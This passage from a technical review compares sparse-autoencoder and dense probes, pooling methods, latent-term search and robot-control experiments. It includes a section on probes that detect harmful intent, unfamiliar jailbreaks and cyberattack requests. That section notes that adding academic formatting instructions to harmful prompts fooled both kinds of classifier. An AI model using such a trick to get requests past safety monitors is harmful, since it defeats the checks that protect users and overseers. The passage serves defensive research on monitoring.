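In the fourth condition, Kantamneni and colleagues trained on the usual data and tested on eight altered datasets, for example with the prompts translated or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Dense logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe. The best latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French ones, because it was not active on the French phrase. The researchers also had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions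 seemed, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This improved performance on two of three datasets, but by far less than the altered inputs had reduced it.

Differences between the tasks may explain the apparent contradiction between the French result and Anthropic's finding that latents worked better on translated prompts. There is no reason to expect a latent for an English phrase to activate on French, but a classifier for dangerous biology can use many latents about pathogens and methods, some of which may be active in every language. Anthropic's classifier also had about 100 times as many active latents because it used the whole prompt.

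Among SAEs of the same width, those with less sparse codes (higher L0) gave better probes on almost every dataset, and so did using more latents per probe. Width itself hardly mattered. These trends are what one would expect if the sparsest codes discard information that the tasks need. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the differences between the eight designs were not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no average gain from SAEs, though SAEs did help on a few datasets.

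### How pooling changes the result

Anthropic had found an advantage for SAE probes when it pooled latents over all the tokens, a setting that the last-token comparison leaves out. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with whole texts. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the SAE probe beat the dense baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. This rose to 19.6 per cent when the SAE probe used the maximum of each latent over all the tokens, as Anthropic had done, and the dense baselines still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7 per cent when they added a dense probe that could also use every token, and used validation scores to choose between the last-token and pooled versions of both the SAE and dense probes.

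The paper describes this sample as 60 datasets, but its detailed results cover 46, and the three percentages correspond to one, nine and four of those 46. The last change, from nine to four, therefore depends on five datasets. Its direction is still informative, because changing only the baseline removed more than half of the SAE's wins. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, promising SAE results kept disappearing once the researchers found a stronger baseline.

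The dense probe that made the difference uses attention pooling. For token activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it learns two directions, $q$ and $v$, and computes

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{u=1}^{n} e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

The direction $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe measures on it. With $q = 0$, all the weights are equal and the probe reduces to mean pooling. A longer $q$ concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. In the earlier 400-token example of softmax attention, doubling the length of $q$ would double the relevant token's score to 10 and raise its weight from 27 to 98 per cent. The probe's weights can thus be nearly sparse across tokens without a sparse code, even though $q$ and $v$ are dense across dimensions.

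Attention pooling helped most on tasks where the relevant words could be anywhere in the text. The dense probe's AUC on hate speech rose from 0.72 with the last token to 0.81 with attention pooling, and its AUC on telling whether a place is in Manhattan rose from 0.78 to 0.87. Pooling made almost no difference on arithmetic questions, where the model has to gather the information at the end.

Anthropic's dense baseline also used the whole prompt, but it took the maximum of each raw dimension. This pools features poorly because a feature is usually a direction spread over many dimensions, and the maxima of different dimensions can come from different tokens. Suppose an activation has two dimensions and the feature lies along (0.71, 0.71). One text has the tokens (3, 3) and (0, 0), so the feature has a strength of about 4.2 on the first token. Another text has the tokens (3, −3) and (−3, 3),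 and the feature is absent from both tokens. Taking the maximum of each dimension gives (3, 3) for both texts, so no classifier can tell them apart from the pooled values.

An SAE latent avoids this problem because the encoder measures a direction on each token before the maximum is taken over tokens. A dense probe that computed $w \cdot x_t$ on every token and then took the highest value would avoid it too, giving 4.2 and 0 for the two texts. Comparing each latent's maximum over tokens with each raw dimension's maximum therefore confuses the effect of sparsity with the effect of measuring a direction first.

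Using the same pooling rule for both probes doesn't always make a comparison fair. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) applies one aggregation function to raw activations for its linear probe and to selected latents for its SAE probe. If that function is the mean, it makes no difference whether pooling happens before or after the linear probe is applied, but if it is the maximum, the raw activations are at a disadvantage. The paper also includes an attention probe, which can choose tokens when reading raw activations.

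Pooling may not explain the whole disagreement with Gallifant and colleagues. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both studies tried pooling, and that they also differ in their models, data, selection of latents and classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues got worse results when they binarised their pooled latents with the same cut-off of 1, but they had pooled by taking the maximum instead of the sum, so the cut-off had a different effect.

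### Mislabelled grammar, and a better search

The best evidence for a sparse probe in Kantamneni and colleagues' study comes from CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. In an SAE with a million latents, one latent that responds to ungrammatical text had an AUC of 0.76. Many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the labels, such as "He will can go" being labelled grammatical.

The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and treated the majority verdict as correct. By this standard, 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13 per cent of labels. The researchers then tested three classifiers trained on the original labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was much more accurate than dense logistic regression.

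A probe with one latent has too few parameters to learn the labellers' habits. This could also explain why sparsity helped here but not in the experiment with flipped labels. A dense probe averages out random flips because they have no pattern. The errors in CoLA may well have a pattern, such as leniency towards certain constructions, and a dense probe with thousands of weights can learn it.

But the test favours any classifier that fits the labels badly. On sentences chosen because their labels are wrong, a classifier that reproduces every label scores zero, while random guessing scores 50 per cent. The three classifiers were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the single latent must have done worse on those with correct labels. Dense logistic regression also revealed many of the same labelling errors when the researchers looked at the cases where it confidently disagreed with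 the labels. The latent's practical advantage is that it came with example texts, which made the problem easy to notice.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a newer positive result. It learns a dictionary and replaces the SAE's encoder with an iterative search for each activation's sparse code, which should avoid the errors that a one-pass encoder makes when directions overlap. On eight text-classification datasets, probes on these codes averaged 92.38, compared with 92.21 for both raw activations and a TopK SAE. They beat raw activations on six of the eight.

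The gain of 0.17 points is about the size of the uncertainty in the dense score, which the paper gives as 0.16, and the paper carries a corrigendum on this comparison. The search also takes far more computation than a single pass. The ordering is still interesting because the probes received the same activations throughout. If it holds up, a better search can recover from the activation some of the information that SAE probes lack, and the sparse format itself does not cause that loss. The datasets do not test the paper's larger claim, which concerns inputs that combine familiar concepts in new ways.

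### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

A probe that relies on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, and so should work better on new kinds of input. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this prediction in 2025 with probes that recognise when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The 3,850 test prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks that did not occur in training. They also included some that look harmful but aren't, such as a request to find synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

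The dense probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, while the best single latent was clearly worse. Probes with at least five latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Some of the loss came from information missing in the SAE's reconstructions, since a dense probe trained on them did slightly worse than one trained on the original activations. Taking the maximum over tokens helped only a little. The researchers suspect that the model gathers evidence of harmful intent on the token that ends the user's turn, so searching the rest of the prompt would add little.

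The SAE did improve the experiment by revealing a flaw in the training data. One of the best latents for separating the two training sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training any probes, so the dense probe also benefited and might have generalised less well without the correction. Anthropic's team similarly found a latent for academic formatting instructions, which their classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness. Adding such instructions to harmful prompts fooled both the latent classifier and the dense one. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that dense probes can also reveal such patterns when researchers examine the text on which the probes respond most strongly.

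In the discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that they provide little evidence about the quality of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make sparse probes generalise better than dense ones. The experiment tests the hypothesis that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, which could be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let a person accept or reject latents according to their meaning.

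The DeepMind team had also become less sure that an ideal SAE should outperform a dense probe. Harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model, and a dense probe can combine as many concepts as it needs. Marks's distinction matters less for the question of noise, however. If everything outside a handful of latents had been noise for this task, deleting it should not have made the probe worse on new prompts. The probes on single neurons and transcoder features described earlier support this conclusion, since the neurons did at least as well without a learned sparse code.

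### Pooling in production probes

Developers who need a reliable probe have so far focused on pooling. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the work behind probes that Google uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. All their probes are dense. They trained most of them on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

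Averaging over all the tokens is nearly useless here, because it divides a signal on 100 of 900,000 tokens by 9,000. Attention pooling trained on short prompts has a similar weakness, because a token with a score of 10 gets only about 2 per cent of the weight among 900,000 tokens.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tried rules based on a maximum. They first pass each token's activation through a small neural network, giving $y_j$ for token $j$. Their MultiMax probe then computes

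$$s = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

where each of the $H$ heads has its own direction $v_h$ and takes the highest value it finds on any token. Ordinary text can't dilute a maximum, but the highest noise value rises with length, from typically about 3.2 standard deviations among 1,000 tokens to 4.8 among 900,000. A cut-off that works on short prompts may therefore be too low for long ones.

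The probe they selected is a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The table gives percentage error rates on long prompts. The last column combines the errors on all the test sets and penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Probe | Score for the whole prompt | Attacks missed | False alarms | Combined error |
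|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean over all tokens | 99.13 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Attention | Weighted mean over all tokens | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Linear | Highest moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 8.63 |
| MultiMax | Highest token for each head | 0.4 | 7.76 | 5.35 |
| Selected probe | Highest ten-token weighted mean | 3.03 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | Weighted mean over all tokens | 1.34 | 1.17 | 2.38 |

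The moving average in the third row gives half its weight to the current token, a quarter to the one before, and so on. If the noise is independent between tokens, this average has 58 per cent as much noise as a single token, while a plain average of ten tokens has 32 per cent. That probably explains some of the difference in false alarms, although the selected probe also scores each token more flexibly.

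Averaging over short windows can also detect a feature that was missed in the earlier example of a 400-token text. The feature had a strength of 2 on five tokens, which was too weak for a cut-off on single tokens and too rare for an average over the whole text. If the five tokens are adjacent, their average still has a strength of 2, but its noise is only 0.45. With the universal threshold adjusted to that noise level, the feature passes about 84 per cent of the time. Words that express a request tend to stand together, so a probe can use their position to separate signal from noise, which an SAE applied to each token separately does not do.

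The last row of the table shows that attention pooling can handle long prompts if it is trained on them. The selected probe has the advantage of not needing long prompts in training. Kramár and colleagues also trained each design from 100 random starting points and found that the choice of design affected the combined error over 13 times as much as picking the best starting point did.

No pooling rule was best on every kind of prompt. The selected probe missed 42 per cent of short attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story, while a design found by automated search missed 28 per cent. The selected probe was uncertain on about 8 per cent of prompts, and passing these to Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the combined error below that of either classifier alone.

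None of these comparisons includes SAE latents, so latents might still do better than raw activations under the same windowed pooling. Anthropic's team had suggested trying attention pooling on both. An experiment comparing the two would need to project each token's activation onto the dense probe's direction before pooling. It would also need to include long prompts, where even a latent that rarely activates falsely has hundreds of thousands of chances to do so.

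## Sparse coding before or after pooling in search, text analysis and robot control

Search systems and text-analysis tools usually need one vector for a whole text, so they have to pool. An SAE can enter at either of two points. It can encode every token's activation, with pooling afterwards, or it can encode a single vector that is already an average over tokens. With $f$ as the encoder and $h_1, \dots, h_n$ as the token activations, the two results are

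$$z_{\text{encode first}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f(h_t), \qquad z_{\text{pool first}} = f\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t\Big)$$

As with simple thresholding, these differ only because $f$ is non-linear.

### What each order keeps

Suppose a latent's value before the ReLU is 3 on one token and −1 on three others. Encoding first gives 3, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.75. Pooling first gives 0, so the latent is off. For a ReLU encoder with fixed weights, the average of the codes is at least as large as the code of the average on every latent. So if a latent in an SAE trained on single tokens is off on every token, it is also off on their average. Averaging first helps only with a lower cut-off that matches the smaller noise in an average, as with the weak, widespread feature in the 400-token example. In practice, that means training a separate SAE on averages.

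A top-k rule adds competition between latents. Suppose three latents have the values (5, 0, 3) on one token and (0, 5, 3) on the next, and the SAE keeps only the largest value. Encoding each token and then averaging gives (2.5, 2.5, 0). Averaging first gives (2.5, 2.5, 3), which the SAE reduces to (0, 0, 3). The first two latents might stand for the individual words and the third for the topic they share, in which case encoding first would lose the topic and pooling first would lose the words.

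The two orders also produce codes of very different sizes, so comparing them often means comparing a large code with a small one. If an SAE encodes each token with 16 active latents, a text of 400 tokens can have up to 6,400 non-zero entries after pooling, though latents that are active on several tokens will reduce that number. If the token vectors are averaged first, an SAE with the same limit produces a code with 16 non-zero entries.

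### SPLADE and Latent Terms

Search is the field where encoding first has the longest record. The precedent is SPLADE, a search model that Formal and others introduced in 2021. As Clavié, Lee and colleagues set out in *Latent Terms* (2026), SPLADE reuses the part of a language model that predicts missing words. If $m_{ij}$ is the score for vocabulary word $j$ at token $i$, the text's weight for that word is

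$$w_j = \max_i \log\big(1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(m_{ij})\big)$$

A text about cats can thus get a weight for "kitty" without containing the word. To score a document against a query, a search engine multiplies their weights for each word and adds the products. Most weights are zero, so the engine can keep a list of the documents with a nonzero weight for each word, and skip every document that shares no nonzero word with the query. This saving in computation, which is unrelated to noise, is the usual reason to use sparse codes in search.

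In SPLADE's formula, the order of thresholding and pooling makes no difference. ReLU and the logarithm are both non-decreasing, so applying them after taking the maximum score gives the same weight as applying them before. A strong score is preserved because SPLADE converts activations into word scores before pooling and then takes the maximum. The order also makes no difference for max-pooled SAE latents with a fixed threshold, but it does for top-k, where whether a latent is kept depends on the other latents on that token.

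SPLADE needs training on search examples and a penalty that keeps its weights sparse. Clavié and colleagues tried to get a similar vocabulary from existing dense models without either. They ran a trained search model on web text and trained a TopK SAE on its last-layer token activations, with 32,768 latents and 16 active per token. To represent a text, they encoded each token, added up the codes and took the square root of each latent's total.

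They then score documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, treating latents as words:

$$s(q,d) = \sum_j w_j(q)\,\log\frac{N - n_j + 0.5}{n_j + 0.5}\;\frac{(k_1 + 1)\,w_j(d)}{w_j(d) + k_1\big(1 - b + b\,\ell_d/\bar\ell\,\big)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents, $n_j$ is the number that contain latent $j$, $\ell_d$ is the document's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length. The logarithm is larger for rarer latents, at about 4.6 for a latent found in 1 per cent of documents and zero for one found in half of them. The fraction makes each repetition of a latent add less than the one before. With the default $k_1$ of 8 and a document of average length, weights of 1, 4 and 16 contribute 1, 3 and 6, and no weight contributes more than 9. The constant $b$ sets how strongly the formula discounts long documents.

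The table gives results on BEIR, a collection of 15 search tasks, and on LIMIT, a simple task with many irrelevant attributes, on which models with one vector per text fail. nDCG@10 is 1 when the best documents fill the top ten in the right order. Recall at 20 is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top 20.

| System | BEIR, nDCG@10 | LIMIT, recall at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 on ordinary words | 0.419 | 0.949 |
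| SPLADE-v3 | 0.502 | 0.665 |
| Contriever, dense | 0.415 | 0.0265 |
| Contriever, Latent Terms | 0.474 | 0.510 |
| Nomic, dense | 0.521 | – |
| Nomic, Latent Terms | 0.526 | – |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, dense | 0.547 | 0.857 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, Latent Terms | 0.500 | 0.832 |

Contriever and Nomic normally compare one dense vector per text. Contriever gained on 12 of the 15 BEIR tasks, but about 70 per cent of its total gain came from three of them. Nomic's small gain depends on tuning BM25 separately for each dataset. On the 14 datasets for which Clavié and colleagues report both tuned and default results, the default BM25 settings average 0.527, just below the 0.530 of Nomic's dense vectors.

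GTE-ModernColBERT is the most informative of the three because it doesn't pool. It keeps a dense vector for every token, finds the best match in the document for each query token, and adds up the match scores. Sparse coding made it worse on BEIR and slightly worse on LIMIT at 20 results. If the codes had worked by removing noise from token vectors, GTE should have gained too. It is more likely that Contriever improved so much on LIMIT because a sum of sparse codes in 32,768 dimensions preserves more of the distinctions between token vectors than a single dense vector does. GTE's recall at 1,000 results on LIMIT did rise from 0.880 to 0.978, so the codes find some documents that its dense matching misses.

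The vocabulary also depends on the dense model's earlier training. The same procedure scored 0.245 on BEIR, far below keyword search, when applied to a BERT model that had not been trained for search.

### How much is BM25's weighting

Latent Terms changes the representation and the scoring formula at once. On five of the BEIR datasets, Clavié and colleagues also scored Nomic's sparse codes with a plain dot product:

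| Representation | Dot product | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Terms on Nomic | 0.381 | 0.582 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.568 | 0.455 |

Nomic's dense vectors average 0.580 on the same five datasets. Converting them to sparse codes without the weighting therefore reduced search quality by a third, and adding the weighting restored it to the dense vectors' level.

Sparsity did make the weighting possible, because counting how many documents contain a latent is useful only if some documents don't, and a dense dimension is non-zero in practically all of them. The rarity weight also reduces noise that averaging doesn't remove, namely whatever most of the texts have in common. Clavié and colleagues attribute the good fit between SAE latents and BM25 to how often the latents are active. A few are active almost everywhere and most are rare, roughly like the words of a language. The penalty in SPLADE's training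 removes such dominant entries, so BM25 has less to down-weight.

Common latents still carry some useful information, though, and giving them little weight works better than removing them. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages in BEIR, deleting the most active 1 per cent of latents lowered nDCG@10 from 0.410 to 0.405, and deleting the most active 10 per cent lowered it to 0.376.

The dot product is also a weak baseline because it doesn't correct for length, so a long document can rank first by accumulating activity. Cosine similarity on the codes, or a dot product with only the rarity weight, would separate the effect of length correction from that of rarity weighting. A dense comparison could subtract the average document vector and shrink the directions in which documents vary most, which is the nearest dense equivalent to discounting common words. Without that comparison, it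 is hard to tell whether the weighting needs a sparse code or dense search has only lacked a similar correction.

### Encoding a vector that is already pooled

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, applied sparse coding after pooling. They trained a BatchTopK SAE on the vectors that SimLM, a search model that produces one vector per passage, gave for the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO and half a million queries. Their search method, concept-level sparse retrieval (CL-SR), uses the active latents as index entries.

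To measure the damage from encoding, they first turned the codes back into dense vectors and searched with those. Their score, MRR@10, is the average across queries of one over the rank of the first correct passage, counting zero if it isn't in the top ten.

| Active latents per passage | Variance left unexplained | MRR@10 | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | – | 0.411 | – |
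| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 76.4% |

The last column shows results from a test of whether the latents have a clear meaning. A language model saw nine passages that strongly activate a latent and one that doesn't, and had to find the odd one out. Sparser codes were easier to understand but worse for search. Search with 128 latents scored a tenth lower than search with the original vectors, which suggests that the discarded part was not all noise. Sparse coding doesn't always cause such a loss. The multilingual search vectors described earlier worked about as well after being converted to a sparse code and back.

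The best version of CL-SR scored 0.368 with an average of 65 active latents per passage. This is below SimLM's 0.411 but above the 0.347 for dense search with reconstructions from 64 latents, so the weighting seems to have recovered part of the loss. CL-SR also beat an early version of SPLADE, which scored 0.340 and needed an index twice the size.

Clavié and colleagues criticise CL-SR for training its SAE on the same passages it then searches, whereas they trained theirs only on general web text. They also describe CL-SR's scoring as an inner product, but Park and colleagues' formula includes weights for rarity, repetition and length, as BM25 does. The scoring formula therefore doesn't explain why CL-SR lost more quality than Latent Terms. The order of sparse coding and pooling is one possible reason. On MS MARCO, Latent Terms raised Contriever's score by about 2 per cent and lowered Nomic's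 by about 2 per cent, while CL-SR lowered SimLM's by 10 per cent. But the models, the scores and the size of the codes also differ, and nobody seems to have run both orders on one search model with equal numbers of non-zero entries.

### Training on averages

The closest comparison is in *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained token-level and chunk-level SAEs on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Both kinds had the same billion tokens of training text, 65,536 latents and an average budget of 128 active latents. The token-level SAEs encode each token and average the codes. The chunk-level SAEs average the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and encode the result, so the whole passage gets about 128 active latents.

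Mean-Chunk, the simplest chunk-level design, reconstructs the average activation of a passage. It differs from a token-level BatchTopK SAE mainly in pooling before sparse coding instead of after. Cross-Chunk receives one passage's average and predicts the average of the neighbouring passage in the same document, which the model processes separately. Details that occur in only one of the passages don't help with this prediction, so training favours the subject they share.

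The task in the search test was to find the other passage from the same document among 749 candidates, where the two passages had almost no words in common. Cross-Chunk put the right passage in the top five for 77.0 per cent of queries, compared with 64.1 per cent for the best token-level SAE, Temporal, which pushes neighbouring tokens towards similar codes. But Cross-Chunk had been trained on nearly the same task, using other documents, so the gap is weak evidence about whether sparse coding should come before or after pooling. Mean-Chunk also did better than the token-level SAEs, by a smaller margin.

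On a different test, it made no difference whether averaging came before or after sparse coding. Wang and colleagues encoded 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields and measured how often a paper's nearest neighbours came from its own field. The share was 66.7 per cent for BatchTopK, 67.8 for Temporal, 66.6 for Mean-Chunk and 70.6 for Cross-Chunk. Mean-Chunk, which averages first, matched BatchTopK even though its code for a passage has far fewer non-zero entries than an average of token codes. Cross-Chunk's improvement came from changing what the SAE had to predict.

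The order did change the latents. A language model judged 34.8 per cent of a random sample of Mean-Chunk latents to represent a stable concept that no surface rule could explain, against 17.2 per cent for BatchTopK. The three-latent example suggests why, since the latent shared by both tokens survived only when pooling came first. Wang and colleagues also looked for latents that detect backtracking in a line of reasoning, then rewrote the test passages to remove giveaway words such as "wait". The Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66 per cent of the passages, while the latents from the token-level SAEs detected under 5 per cent. The token codes may still have held the information, because each SAE could use only one latent and a classifier reading many token-level latents might have done much better. On the original passages, which included the giveaway words, the Temporal SAE was the most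 sensitive.

### Sums, averages and maxima in text analysis

In search, the task isn't known until the query arrives, and someone exploring a collection of texts may not know what to look for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for such exploration. Llama 3.3 70B processes each text, a ready-made SAE encodes every token at layer 50, and the tool keeps the maximum value of each of the 65,536 latents over the text. Most of the latents already have a short description, so the result can be read as a list of thousands of labels.

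One use is finding how two sets of texts differ by counting the texts in each set that activate each latent. On film descriptions with known genres and on answers written in known tones, the top latents matched the true difference with average scores of 0.75 and 0.8 out of 1. Jiang and colleagues used this method to compare Grok-4's answers with those of nine other models. The results suggested that Grok-4 more often clarifies ambiguous questions, and a language model judge found this behavior in 20 percentage points more of its answers. Having language models propose the differences directly cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences.

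The tool can also find properties that occur together. The researchers added ten texts with planted combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the planted pairs. A language model that read the whole collection found some of these pairs in some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

For clustering and search, a user can keep only the latents whose descriptions fit a chosen property, such as tone. Dense vectors have no such list of described features. In searches for texts with a given property, SAE vectors matched or beat dense ones. As with removing language from search vectors, the benefit comes from specifying what counts as noise, either by hand or through a query, and the sparse code makes that noise easy to remove.

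Taking the maximum and counting any activity as present produces more false positives as texts get longer. If a latent fires wrongly on one token in 10,000, it wrongly marks 4 per cent of texts with 400 tokens and 18 per cent of texts with 2,000. A model that writes longer answers will therefore appear to have more of nearly every property. The judge's check catches latents that are plainly wrong, but it doesn't remove the effect of length altogether, because a longer answer also has more chances to actually contain a given property.

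Whether a sum or a maximum is better depends on how much repetition matters for the task. In a text of 400 tokens, suppose one latent has strength 5 on a single token and another has strength 1 on 40 tokens. Their sums are 5 and 40, and their maxima are 5 and 1, so the two rules rank them in opposite orders. The repeated latent is usually a better guide to what the document is about. Clavié and colleagues found that sums beat maxima in search by a small but consistent margin, which they also attribute to the maximum discarding repeated weak evidence. The maximum, used by Jiang and colleagues and by the pooled SAE probes discussed earlier, suits detecting whether something occurs at all, because one strong token is enough. Sums and averages differ only by a factor of the text's length, so they give identical rankings under cosine similarity, which Wang and colleagues used for search.

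Pooling can also blur a comparison of which latents are active. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured the overlap between the latents active in Gemma-3-27B for an English sentence and for a reworded Russian version of it. With only the last token, the overlap averaged 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Mean pooling ranked the comparisons in the same order but did not cleanly separate related sentences from unrelated ones. An average of token codes is non-zero wherever any token's code is, so two unrelated sentences may overlap because their ordinary words activate some of the same latents.

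### One vector written back to fifty positions

The largest reported gap between token codes and pooled codes comes from robot control. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. One of them, $\pi_{0.5}$, plans 50 consecutive actions at a time, with one token for each. The researchers replaced a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstructions while a simulated robot carried out its tasks.

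One SAE encoded and reconstructed each of the 50 tokens. Another encoded their average, and its single output vector went to all 50 positions. In tests on two layers, the robot succeeded in 314 of 480 attempts (65.4 per cent) with the per-token SAE and in 13 of 480 (2.7 per cent) with the pooled SAE.

This mostly tests the effect of writing the same vector back to all 50 positions. After the replacement, the activations at that layer no longer distinguish between approaching an object, gripping it and letting go. Copying a dense average to all 50 positions would erase the same differences. The pooled SAE reconstructed the averages well, explaining over 95 per cent of their variance.

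Grant and colleagues provide some evidence for this reading. In three other models, they added the SAE's change to the original activations instead of overwriting them, so each position kept its differences from the others. The success rate with the pooled code rose from 0 to 73 per cent in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2 to 82 per cent in GR00T and from 3 to 100 per cent in X-VLA. They tried this in only one setting per model, and not at all in $\pi_{0.5}$. The results also don't prove that the pooled code holds enough information to control a robot, because the original activations still carry most of that information past the SAE.

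Overwriting did not harm every model. These are success rates averaged over layers, as percentages:

| Model | No SAE | Token codes | Pooled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |

Grant and colleagues conclude that the action tokens in X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T are nearly alike, so averaging them loses little. A simpler explanation for SmolVLA is that its SAEs replaced only the output of the MLP block and left the rest of the residual stream unchanged. Averaging first was clearly better only for X-VLA. If its tokens really are nearly alike, encoding them separately may introduce 50 different reconstruction errors, while encoding their average introduces one, but this is a guess.

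A separate experiment includes the missing dense control. The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words, so that the robot did not know its task, and then added at each position the difference between the activations for the true instruction and those for the filler. In X-VLA, this restored the right task in 50 of 90 attempts. Passing the activations through a token-level SAE first gave a similar result, 54. Averaging the difference over positions without an SAE reduced successes to 14, and averaging it and using the pooled SAE reduced them to 2, no better than a random direction. GR00T succeeded in 93, 88, 24 and 10 of 100 attempts in the same four conditions. Averaging alone therefore accounts for at least three quarters of the loss in both models, and the pooled SAE accounts for the rest.

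The tests on $\pi_{0.5}$ also show how sparsity affects performance without pooling. With 32 active latents per token, the robot succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts, compared with 88 per cent with no SAE. With 128 active latents, it succeeded in 85 per cent, compared with 86 per cent with no SAE. Only the sparser code removed something the robot needed, and neither code improved on the original activations.

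### Learned weights and separate concept lists

A dense system can also avoid the harm from averaging by learning which tokens to average. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (Brothers, 2025) analyses this approach for inputs in which $k$ of $N$ vectors matter for the task and the rest are noise. The loss is the mean squared distance between the pooled vector and the relevant vectors, so the best pooled vector is the average of the relevant ones, which gives each of them a weight of $1/k$ and the noise vectors a weight of zero.

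Average pooling reaches this optimum only if there is no noise or if the noise vectors have the same average as the relevant ones. Max pooling reaches it only if there is a single relevant vector and it has the largest value in every dimension. Each gets worse as the data move away from its ideal case. Attention pooling can come close to the optimum at any ratio of relevant tokens to noise if its attention scores separate the two well enough.

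How well is easy to work out if all relevant tokens have one score and all the others have a score lower by $M$. The relevant tokens then get a combined weight of

$$\frac{k\,e^{M}}{k\,e^{M} + N - k}$$

For this to reach 99 per cent with one relevant token among 400, $M$ must be at least 10.6. The minimum is 6.8 with 40 relevant tokens among 400, and 13.8 with one among 10,000. The required margin grows slowly, with the logarithm of the noise, but the model has to learn it from examples. If scores also vary among the relevant tokens, the highest one takes most of the weight, and the bounds that Brothers proves get looser.

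The proposed remedy computes the scores by comparing each vector with one that is certain to be relevant, such as the token for the player the network controls in a game. Transformers with this kind of pooling handled irrelevant inputs better than those with average or max pooling in games with several players, a puzzle with keys and boxes, and image classification. None of these tests included a sparse code.

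In search, the obvious vector to compare tokens with is the query, but a search engine has to prepare its documents before any query arrives, when it is still unclear which tokens will matter. It can store all the token vectors and select among them later, as GTE-ModernColBERT does, or it can store a pooled code that keeps many possible topics separate. Sparse codes have their clearest advantage over learned dense pooling when the query is unknown, whereas a classifier with one fixed task can learn its weights in advance.

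A system can also leave the codes unpooled. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes an encoder that reduces each token's activation to its top-k concepts, and a second language model that uses the resulting lists to answer questions about the model that produced the activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the lists to one task. The second model gets information about the first model's internal state only through these lists. The encoder learns the concepts from ordinary web text divided into three parts. During this training, the second model predicts the last part from its beginning and the concepts that the encoder found in the middle part.

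In this arrangement, the second model's attention aggregates the tokens and can weight them differently for each question. It is also a stricter test of a code than replacing activations inside a model, because no dense signal can bypass the code. To measure how much sparsity helps or hurts, one would train an identical second model on the full activations and compare the two models' answers. A third model, given only the questions, would show how much a language model can guess without the code or the activations.

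## Steering vectors filtered through a sparse autoencoder

A steering vector is also a result of pooling, although it averages over examples and not over the tokens of one text. A common recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition, starts from $N$ multiple-choice questions. The model reads each question once with an answer that shows the desired behaviour and once with an answer that doesn't. The vector is the average difference between the activations on the answer token:

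$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^+ - h_i^-)$$

Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the model's activations, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

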